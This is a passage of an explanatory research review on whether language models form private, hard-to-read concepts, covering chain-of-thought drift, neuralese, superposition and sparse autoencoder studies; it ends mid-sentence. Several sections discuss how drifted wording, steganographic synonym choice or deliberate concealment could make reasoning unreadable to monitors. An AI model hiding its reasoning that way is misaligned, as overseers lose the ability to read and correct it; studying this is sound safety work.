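# Can language models develop private token-level concepts that people cannot readily interpret?

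## What a private concept would be, and what would count as evidence for one

A private concept is a distinction that a model uses consistently, that affects its behaviour, and that people cannot recover from the ordinary meaning of any word or symbol. Many large language models write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is far easier to read than the numbers the models work with internally. Readers can use it to understand why a model did something only if the model uses words in roughly the same sense as they do. Whether models have private concepts depends partly on the definition, since strange text can arise in several ways, some of which involve no concept.

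### From text to numbers and back

Software called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. The full set of tokens available to a model is its vocabulary. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, as OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains, and "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front may all become different tokens. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which a tokenizer can split into six pieces: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Tokens therefore correspond only loosely to human words. Nobody can say what "ik" means, because it is only a fragment of a longer name.

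A typical tokenizer would cut the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" into eight tokens, one for each word. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites the numbers and mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the numbers at any given layer are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model turns the activations at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, here " Austin", adds it to the text and runs the process again. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarizes this process as words going in, becoming long lists of numbers, and coming out as words.

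To complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku first represents Texas, which the sentence never mentions, and then answers Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses this example because researchers can see the intermediate step inside the model and manipulate it. Such a step involves features, which are directions or small subspaces in the activations that stand for something the model tracks. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, treats features as the building blocks of a model's computation. A list of a thousand numbers marks a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and the further the point lies along a feature's direction, the more strongly that feature is present. Models can fit in more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call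 superposition. Features come without labels, and although people already had a word for the one in the Dallas example, nothing in the mechanism guarantees that they will have a word for every feature.

A single pass through a model's layers allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. For harder problems, reasoning models write a chain of thought, which is text that a model produces before it answers and reads back as it goes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, liken it to working memory. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information from a late layer can return to an early one only through the text, so any long enough series of steps has to pass through written tokens. The text must therefore hold information the model needs, but people won't necessarily be able to understand it. Korbak and colleagues grant that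 a model could conceivably give its tokens quite different meanings that people can't decode. They think this is unlikely by default, because models first learn from human writing and tend to keep its patterns.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can weaken those habits. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the tokens of the better-scoring attempts more likely. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer and puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes this training as maximising only the probability of a correct answer *y* given the prompt *x*, so the chain of thought *z* matters only insofar as it leads to a correct answer. Some developers deliberately leave the chain of thought unsupervised. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that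 OpenAI does so because the model then has no direct incentive to keep misaligned ideas out of its chain of thought. By the same logic, the model has no direct incentive to keep writing it in ordinary English.

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, points out two things that work against private concepts. Developers usually penalise a model for straying too far from how it wrote before this training, and the model still has to give answers people can follow. Schulz adds that the penalty might miss a word that keeps its usual place in the sentence while its meaning changes.

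### Three things called private

People use "private" for at least three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

One kind of private concept is an internal feature that people have no word for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe human and machine concepts as overlapping sets and focus on the concepts that only machines have. Their example is the 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it reflected a general pattern that people have yet to identify. In chess, researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Neither program is a language model, but the chess result shows that people can learn concepts they have no word for.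 In response to the objection that a long description in existing vocabulary can replace a missing word, Hewitt and colleagues concede that such a description may be possible but argue that it would be too clumsy to think with. If that is the only difficulty, a feature without a word is more a gap in our vocabulary than a concept we cannot understand.

A visible token can also be private if its effect on the model differs from its human meaning. Language drift is any movement of a model's writing away from ordinary human usage during training. It is a meaning shift when a familiar word stays but comes to mean something else. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) discusses the odd vocabulary of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and sketches how this might happen. A model could begin to use a standard English word in a slightly different sense,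 then move further from the original sense with more training, and other words could follow. A reader would have no reason to question such a word, because it looks familiar.

A private concept could also be a convention that only models share. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies pairs of neural networks that learn to cooperate by sending each other messages. In one game, two cars have to cross an intersection without seeing each other. They could avoid a collision by reporting their exact positions at every moment, or by announcing only when they enter and leave. Because the messages are lists of numbers, an onlooker cannot tell directly which strategy the cars use. The convention is private because another model can interpret the messages but outsiders cannot readily do so. A convention needs a listener that responds as the sender's use requires, so a token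 that has a peculiar effect on one model but is noise to every other would not qualify.

Meaning shifts and shared conventions can both appear in the tokens that models write, but a wordless feature can operate entirely in the activations while the text looks ordinary. Finding such a feature is therefore not evidence that the model's words have changed meaning.

### Three tests

The definition of a private concept breaks down into three tests that evidence can pass or fail.

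- **Consistent use.** The token or feature turns up in the same circumstances again and again, regularly enough for an observer to predict new cases.
- **Effect on behaviour.** If someone removes it, inserts it or swaps it for something else, the model acts differently.
- **No recovery from ordinary usage.** A competent reader who knows the language and the subject, and goes by what the words normally mean, gets the meaning wrong or cannot find one.

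Andreas and colleagues give two precise definitions of what a message means. A speaker in situation *x*ₐ sends a message *z* to a listener in situation *x*_b, who then takes an action *u*. Under the first definition, the meaning of *z* is the belief it justifies about the speaker's situation, *p*(*x*ₐ | *z*, *x*_b). Under the second, it is the behaviour it brings about in the listener, *p*(*u* | *z*, *x*_b). The two definitions can lead to different translations. Suppose one language has a name for each of three shapes, while another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the shape. "Many" best conveys the belief behind "hexagon", but in this example only "few" makes the listener pull the correct lever. A translation chosen purely for its effect would therefore tell the listener something false. Consistent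 use and effect on behaviour need separate tests because we can know what a token makes a model do without knowing what it stands for.

To compare a message with a candidate translation *z′*, the authors measure how far apart the two beliefs are, averaged over the contexts in which the message occurs:

*q*(*z*, *z′*) = E[ D_KL( β(*z*, *x*_b) ‖ β(*z′*, *x*_b) ) ]

Here β is the belief that a message justifies, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is zero when they are identical. The measure was designed for messages between networks, but it would also suit a word in a chain of thought. Let *z* be the word as the model uses it and *z′* the same word in its dictionary sense. If *q* is close to zero, ordinary reading recovers the meaning and the word is not private, whereas a large *q* means that someone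 who reads the word in its ordinary sense will be misled.

Two of the checks that Korbak and colleagues recommend are relevant to these tests. Researchers can perturb a chain of thought and see whether the final output changes, which measures its effect on behaviour. They can also have another language model judge how clear and coherent the text is. But a clarity score is a poor guide to whether readers can recover the meaning, because a clear sentence can still mislead them.

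### An invented case

A model that plans rail journeys might be rewarded only for giving the right arrival time. On one problem, its chain of thought might read: "Change at Leeds. Lantern lantern lantern. The route is tidy. Arrive 14:10." Most readers will notice the odd use of "lantern" and overlook "tidy".

Suppose researchers remove the word "lantern" from a thousand chains of thought, let the model continue from there, and get the same arrival times. The word then fails the test of effect, and its presence is probably a side effect of reinforcement learning, which makes every token in a successful attempt a little more likely, including tokens that contributed nothing. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who happens to win in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

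If accuracy falls instead, that still would not show that the model has a private concept. Extra tokens give a model more positions at which to compute, whatever the tokens are. Filler might also push a stale line of reasoning further back in the text, or the model might do worse on text unlike what it usually writes. A better experiment replaces "lantern" with a row of dots. If the model does just as well with the dots, the word helped only by taking up space.

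1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange text and predicts what each would look like. Removing the text should greatly reduce performance if it is a working language, reduce it somewhat if it serves to clear the context, and have little or no effect if it is a leftover with no function. Deliberate concealment should be most common where the context suggests that a human will read the text. Penalising aimless drift should not reduce performance. A clash between two learned habits should appear mainly on unusual questions.

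Suppose that over several hundred journeys the model writes "tidy" only when every connection allows at least twelve minutes, however many changes there are. If researchers insert "tidy" into a chain of thought with a four-minute connection, the model stops checking and answers, but if they insert "neat", it keeps checking. People who read the transcripts think "tidy" means that the journey has few changes. The word passes all three tests, even though it appears in a plain English sentence that any clarity score would rate highly.

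### How hard is hard to read?

Legibility is how well a reader other than the model can follow a text, and it comes in degrees. Text that is merely unfamiliar is at the easy end. Clipped grammar, abbreviations, technical jargon or a sudden change from English to Chinese may slow readers down, but those with the right background can work out the correct meaning from ordinary usage alone. Such text therefore fails the third test.

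Further along is text that people can interpret only after study. Its ordinary meaning is misleading or inadequate, but someone who collects enough uses and runs enough experiments can work out what it means. The invented "tidy" is an example, since its meaning fits into one sentence once somebody has discovered it. A drifted language could be another, since people do learn unknown languages, and Schulz compares reading a drifted language to encountering an unknown one, with recognisable characters and perhaps word-like shapes but no evident meaning.

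The most extreme case is text that resists translation, which Schulz calls alien reasoning. Schulz compares its reader to a layperson faced with a proof in a very abstract area of mathematics. The layperson may know the individual words but needs a great deal of further knowledge to follow the proof, and no simple paraphrase exists. Readability also depends heavily on the reader, since mathematicians do read such proofs. The grandmasters in the chess experiment could learn AlphaZero's concepts partly because their own understanding was already so close to those concepts. A claim that people cannot read a model's text is therefore incomplete without details of which people tried, how long they tried and what tools they had.

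Steganography, hiding a message inside normal-looking text, does not fit on this scale. A model might, for instance, encode information in its choice between synonyms. The plain reading would then be correct but would miss the hidden message.

### The word "neuralese"

Writers on this subject often use the word "neuralese", but with different meanings. Andreas and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for the vectors that their networks exchanged. It later came to cover the reasoning of a single model. In Schulz's strict usage, neuralese means feeding activations directly back into earlier layers without first converting them to tokens. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes one way to do this. The model sets aside a span of positions that correspond to no token in the vocabulary, so there is no word to read there. At each of these positions, it uses the last-layer activations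 from the previous position in place of a token embedding. Odd text does not count as neuralese in this sense, since it still consists of tokens.

Unwritten reasoning can sometimes be translated. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examined models that reason in this way. Where the unwritten steps were necessary for performance, the researchers could decode the expected line of reasoning in up to 65–93% of the cases the models got right.

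Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, uses "neuralese" loosely to mean reasoning in a form that humans cannot reliably understand or monitor, which includes garbled English as well as vectors. Hashim was writing about a dispute over OpenAI's model Astra, which The Information had reported uses recurrent depth, a technique that runs some internal layers repeatedly. According to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"*, this leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI denied that Astra is a neuralese model, and Pachocki said that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Semafor's headline was *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*. Those thoughts would be private because the model never writes them down,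 whereas a word with a shifted meaning, like "tidy", appears in the text. A model could have unwritten thoughts without shifted words, or the reverse.

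## Studies of activations: features that match no word

Reasoning that a model never writes down still passes through its activations, which are lists of numbers. Researchers with access to the model can record all of these numbers, but finding out what they represent is hard. A neuron is a single unit in a layer that produces one of the numbers. Neurons in language models rarely track just one thing, so researchers usually cannot compile a dictionary of the model's concepts by noting what activates each neuron.

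### Why one neuron responds to many things

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example of a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues noted that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models. They proposed that this is because of superposition, in which feature directions overlap.

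To show that this can happen, they trained networks small enough to understand completely. Such a network receives a list of features *x*, squeezes it into a shorter list *h*, and then tries to recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction for one feature. Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ measures how far *h* lies along each direction. Adding the constant *b* adjusts the results, and ReLU replaces any negative ones with zero.

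The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), which form three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. If *b* is zero and the input is red alone, *h* is (1, 0), and measuring it along the three arrows gives (1, −0.5, −0.5). The negative numbers are interference, which arises because the arrows are not perpendicular. ReLU sets them to zero, leaving (1, 0, 0), which is the original input. The same process also recovers green alone and blue alone.

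When red and green are both present, their arrows add up to (1/2, √3/2), and the readouts are (0.5, 0.5, −1). After ReLU, the network outputs red and green at half strength, (0.5, 0.5, 0), instead of the correct (1, 1, 0). If all three colours are present, the arrows cancel and the network outputs (0, 0, 0).

Sharing dimensions in this way leads to fewer mistakes when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. Suppose each colour occurs independently with probability *p*. The sharing network makes a mistake whenever two or more colours occur together, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A network without sharing could give red and green a dimension each and ignore blue, and would then be wrong whenever blue occurs, with probability *p*. If *p* is one half, both networks are wrong on half of all inputs. If *p* is one in a hundred, the network that ignores blue is wrong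 on one input in a hundred, and the sharing network on about three in ten thousand.

Most things a language model might track are rare in this sense. Very few tokens in ordinary text relate to Martin Luther King, for example. In one experiment by Elhage and colleagues, a network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so there is room for far more features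 than neurons. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this applies beyond toy networks to real ones.

The colour example also shows why a polysemantic neuron is not, by itself, evidence of a private concept. The network stores only red, green and blue. The first number in *h* is 1 for red and −1/2 for green and for blue, so someone who watched only that neuron would see it react to all three colours and might suspect that it tracks a property for which people have no word. But the neuron is only one of the axes along which the numbers are listed, and once we know the three arrows, we can describe everything it does in ordinary words. A polysemantic neuron may behave consistently and affect the output, and it would still fail the test of no recovery from ordinary usage. It need not even serve a purpose, since *Spectral Superposition* (2026) notes that training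 can settle into polysemantic arrangements that good performance does not strictly require.

The directions could still stand for something unfamiliar. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that people understand, but hesitated because a program such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might discover an important chemical structure that nobody would recognise at first.

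### Sparse autoencoders

The most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If *x* is now the model's list of activations at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of entry *i* and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly that entry is active, which is never negative and usually zero. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

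‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the entries. λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and a shorter sum. In the colour example, if the autoencoder were trained on thousands of values of *h*, most of them would lie along one of three arrows, and the dictionary that minimises the total would contain those arrows. The formula doesn't measure meaning, but researchers hope that the entries that give short, accurate sums are also the units with which the model computes.

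Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained dictionaries with about one million, four million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active at any token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on OpenAI's GPT-4.

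Many of the Claude entries had a clear interpretation. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to particular countries or famous people. An entry for errors in code responded to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to a spelling mistake in English prose. This entry also affected how the model dealt with errors. When the researchers forced it to a high value, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they forced it to a strongly negative value, the model predicted what faulty code would have printed without the fault.

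Some of these features match no word but are easy to understand. One is active on the name of any function that adds numbers, even a function that only calls another function that adds. Another is active at particular positions in a list, whatever the list contains. English has no noun for either, but such gaps in vocabulary are mostly harmless, because a short phrase describes each feature well enough to predict where it will be active in new text.

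However, a label can accurately describe a feature's strongest activations but reveal little about its weaker, more frequent ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. It says that most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text is irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported that strong activations closely fitted their descriptions, while weaker ones were less specific and, for this feature, included other San Francisco landmarks. They argued that strong activations matter most for behaviour.

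### Different dictionaries for the same model

If autoencoders found the units a model actually uses, training one twice should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights. They paired each entry in one dictionary with its best match in the other and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted an entry as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it back.

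Two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their entries, while two for the much larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of the entries in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a one-line description of it predicted its activity well. A single dictionary thus misses many features that people could interpret. An older autoencoder design was more consistent across seeds, but larger dictionaries agreed less than smaller ones.

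In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. On average, a dictionary entry reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. Most entries recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule compared only the directions used to reconstruct activations. How much the instability matters depends on what the entries that fail to recur do.

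Gerasimov and colleagues then found that removing unstable entries did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. The unstable entries mostly tracked fragments of spelling, punctuation and capital letters. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable entries. Yet taken together, the unstable entries covered much the same region of the activations in every run, though the autoencoders divided that region differently. An odd entry is therefore a poor candidate for a private concept if it appears in only one dictionary and barely affects the model when removed.

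The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two entries in the middle one and eleven in the largest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that dictionaries do not approach a canonical set of units as they grow. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

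Researchers tested whether smaller dictionaries were complete by adding entries from larger ones. If the reconstruction improved, the added entry carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Of 1,536 entries for GPT-2, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one for the phrase "make sure". The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the entries of the first to test whether those entries could be divided. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split an entry for rugby into parts that included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. These breakdowns were approximate, since the second autoencoder accounted for 55% of the variation in the entries.

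The sparsity penalty explains why such compounds arise. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary can list all six, and a blue square activates two entries. A large dictionary can instead list all nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary scores better because it uses fewer active entries, even though the model never combined the colour with the shape. An entry that seems to have no name may likewise be a combination of features that people can name.

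Neighbouring entries can also be hard to tell apart. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that researchers fix the number of entries in advance and put no limit on how similar they may be. As a result, several entries can each have a sensible description without being clearly distinct. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary's size to suit the task. This is reasonable engineering advice, but it means that we cannot count a model's concepts by counting dictionary entries.

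### What the dictionaries leave out

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet each left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest, 65% of the 34 million entries never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

London boroughs are a familiar concept, so a missing feature for one doesn't suggest that the model's concepts are alien. Features were missing mainly for concepts that were rare in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding a dedicated feature for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion live entries. The model might also represent such a concept by combining several broader features, without needing a dedicated one.

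*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the part of the activations that autoencoders leave unexplained into a component that a simple linear formula can predict from the activations and a component that it cannot. The linear component shrinks as dictionaries grow. In the middle layers of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear component stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active entries per token did not change. Allowing more active entries reduced it but made the sums longer and less readable. Training larger dictionaries of the same kind will therefore not account for everything. The remainder could contain concepts that nobody has named or distortions that the autoencoder itself introduces, and we cannot tell which from the size of the error.

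### Features that need more than one dimension

Sparse autoencoders assume that each feature lies along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that do not. To qualify, a feature must be irreducible, meaning that no rotation of the space separates it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude count as two features because they can vary independently. A set of labels for dog breeds is also reducible, because the labels never apply together.

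To find such features, they grouped dictionary entries that point in similar directions and examined the activations that each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, and so did the months. If *k* is the number of the day, an ideal version of the circle puts it at

(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7))

Counting forward two days is then a fixed rotation, and the count passes from Sunday to Monday without a special rule.

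Some models also use these circles to answer questions. Engels and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and the models got 31 and 29 right. They then edited the activations at the starting day, moving the point on the circle to another day's position and replacing everything else with its average over all the questions. The answers shifted towards those for the new starting day. In early layers, this edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only eight of the 49 questions correctly, so finding a neat shape in a model's activations doesn't show that the model can use it for a particular task.

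An ordinary dictionary tends to cover such a circle with many overlapping entries, none of which captures it alone. Someone who examined one entry at a time might see only a puzzling mixture of weekdays, even though the whole circle represents the familiar cycle of the week.

The search turned up few other interpretable examples. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked only ninth on a combined score for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues did not know why they found so few. They may have failed to interpret some of the other high-scoring groups, most such features may need more than two dimensions, their method may have been too weak, or few such features may exist. Those other groups are among the better places to look for concepts without a name, but a high score is purely statistical and does not show that the model uses the group.

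Later work gives a reason to be careful when interpreting such shapes. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" moved the representation slightly towards Monday, which suggested that positions between two days might encode the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation around the circle in equal steps, the model's behaviour barely changed near each day and changed rapidly in between, as though the circle were seven separate states. Mentioning a clock time shifted the representation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days lay 44 to 60 degrees apart. The phrase "very rainy", which has nothing to do with time, caused shifts of similar size.

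The model represented the time of day in a direction almost perpendicular to the circle. Pushing the activation along that direction changed the model's predicted time by one to two hours, while pushing it around the circle had almost no effect. Gupta and colleagues also examined tens of thousands of passages of natural text and found the gaps between the days essentially empty. A researcher who trusted the circle might have wrongly concluded that the model had a concept halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, in a part of the space that the model doesn't use.

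### How many features get a reliable description

Nobody can read through millions of features, so researchers use language models to describe them. One model is given passages that activate a feature and writes a short description. Another uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. *C²R* (2026) reports a check in which the automatic judge's verdicts matched those of people 97.3% of the time. This supports using a model in place of human raters, but it cannot show that a description captures what the feature does. *DECODE* (2026) notes that autoencoder features come with no correct explanations to compare the generated ones against.

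The results depend heavily on what counts as success. Paulo and Belrose's descriptions for a small model scored 0.72 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a much stricter test to Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. For each dictionary entry, a judge read ten strongly activating passages, all from different documents. An entry passed if at least six of the ten shared a stable concept or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain the activity. Of 1,000 entries drawn at random from a standard dictionary, only 17.2% passed.

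A feature that responds to semicolons is easy to describe but fails this test, so the other 82.8% do not necessarily stand for things people cannot name. Wang and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, using the same layer of the same model and the same number of entries. The share that passed rose to 34.8%. Averaging favours broad topics, so the new dictionary does not necessarily represent the model more accurately. But the model had not changed, so the standard dictionary's low score reflects the autoencoder at least as much as the model's concepts.

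Some entries have the opposite problem, because their descriptions overstate what they detect. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines a feature that was active while a model broke problems into parts. The feature was just as active on a sentence about a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle, because it tracked certain vocabulary rather than a step in reasoning. Wang and colleagues found something similar for backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach for another. After they rewrote passages to remove cue words such as "wait", the standard dictionary's feature detected less than 5% of the cases, while the averaged dictionary's feature detected 66%.

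A dictionary can also look readable on average when its most active features are hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared hundreds of autoencoders and weighted each feature by its share of the total activity. In dictionaries with thousands of features, the ten most frequently active supplied a median of 7.8% of the activity at each input, and in some dictionaries over 30%. The dominant features were systematically harder to interpret than the others and more often duplicated one another.

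This finding counts most strongly against the view that unnamed features are unimportant leftovers. It is compatible with the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that features that recur across seeds tend to have better descriptions, because a feature's share of the activity is different from its stability, and a feature with both could still lack a good description. Zhang and Wang interpret the obscurity of dominant features as a failure of the autoencoders, which may be packing several concepts into one entry. *DECODE* also treats features that respond to unrelated passages without a coherent pattern as a product of the autoencoder. Both explanations are plausible, but to rule out an unfamiliar concept, someone would have to take such an entry apart and find familiar components.

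### The vocabulary inside the model

A simpler mismatch between a model's units and the text it reads can be seen without an autoencoder. Tokens often split words, so the model has to put the words back together. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) proposes that models learn an implicit vocabulary of these larger units. It would include words like "northeastern", names like "Neil Young" and idioms like "break a leg", whose meaning cannot be worked out from "break" and "leg".

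In the early layers of two Llama models, information about the individual tokens of a multi-token word or name disappears from the activations at its last token. One would expect this if the models replaced the pieces with a single representation of the whole, but it is only indirect evidence that they do.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) tests whether a model combines the tokens of a word into a single representation of the whole word. The researchers gave a model a word that takes up several tokens, copied the activations at its last token from each layer in turn, and inserted them into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. If the model then wrote the complete word, those activations must have contained all of it. This worked from at least one layer for 77.4% of the words. The other 22.6% could not be retrieved from any layer, which may mean that the model has no single representation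 of them, or only that the method failed to retrieve it. The researchers also split words that normally have a token of their own into several tokens, and the model could reassemble those as well.

These items have no token of their own, and a list of the model's tokens would never reveal them. In that limited sense, models do have an internal vocabulary that is not visible in the text. But it is closer to human language than the tokens are, because the model recovers words and names that the tokenizer had cut up. Readers who know English know what "northeastern" means. (Training a model to use an entirely new word is a different matter, in which the meaning comes from the training and not from ordinary language.)

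A single word can also activate several features. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes an occurrence of "growing" that activates only four. Two of them capture the "-ing" form of "grow", and together the four describe the word's role in its sentence. Usually more features are active, and some are hard to connect with the word's meaning. We should therefore not expect features to match English words one to one, even in a model with no unusual concepts.

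Other features match words in many languages at once. Many features in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, which came from the model's middle layer, responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. When they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, the bridge feature was the most active on average in every language tested.

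Different languages share only some of a model's features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It found common features for smallness and for opposites in the middle of the model, and features specific to each language near the input and the output. A shared feature belongs to no particular word, but its meaning is what the translations have in common. If a model reasoned with such features and wrote the result in whichever language was most readily available, the text might look strange without having any private meaning.

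### Alien concepts or artefacts

Most autoencoder entries that nobody can name probably correspond to nothing the model uses, rather than showing that the model divides up the world in a way that people do not. Many entries change with the random seed, and in GPT-2 the most changeable ones hardly affected the model's behaviour. The sparsity penalty also combines familiar features, and autoencoders split multi-dimensional features into pieces that make little sense on their own. In Qwen3.5-9B, changing the tool doubled the share of entries that passed as stable concepts.

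The artefact argument also weakens the evidence for features that do have names. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and others, who trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, and still obtained plausible automatic descriptions. Neither a convincing label nor a missing one therefore proves that a model has a concept, whether familiar or alien. Interventions are better evidence. Altering the code-error feature changes the model's answers in the expected way, which is stronger evidence than thousands of labels.

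However, the methods are also biased against finding unfamiliar concepts. Templeton and colleagues chose the features they described in detail partly because they were straightforward to interpret. Automatic descriptions are short, and Wang and colleagues' prompt limited them to 30 words. Such short descriptions could fail to capture a concept that is intricate but perfectly regular, or one that only specialists would recognise. Methods that turn activations into longer passages of text might do better, though they are also limited to existing words.

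A strong candidate for a private concept would have to pass all three tests, recur across random seeds and dictionary sizes, and remain unclear to experts who had time to run their own experiments. None of the features described above meets all these conditions. The unnamed groups found by Engels and colleagues lack evidence of any effect, and language models, not experts, wrote the failed descriptions of the dominant entries studied by Zhang and Wang.

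## Experiments on words and strings that models read differently from people

Researchers can also look for private concepts in text by changing a word or string in a prompt and measuring how the model's behaviour changes, which does not require labelling activations. In most of these experiments, researchers either trained a token to have an unusual effect or used a computer to search for a string that had one. The results show what models can respond to, but not that ordinary training leads a model to write words with private meanings.

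### Teaching a frozen model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues, who argue that people need new words to understand AI, also devised a way to teach such words to a model. Their method, neologism learning, adds one token to the vocabulary and freezes every number in the model except that token's embedding. Researchers put the token into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a … answer", where it fills the gap. They pair each request with one response that shows a chosen behaviour and one that does not. Training then looks for the embedding *E* that makes the average loss over all these examples as small as possible:

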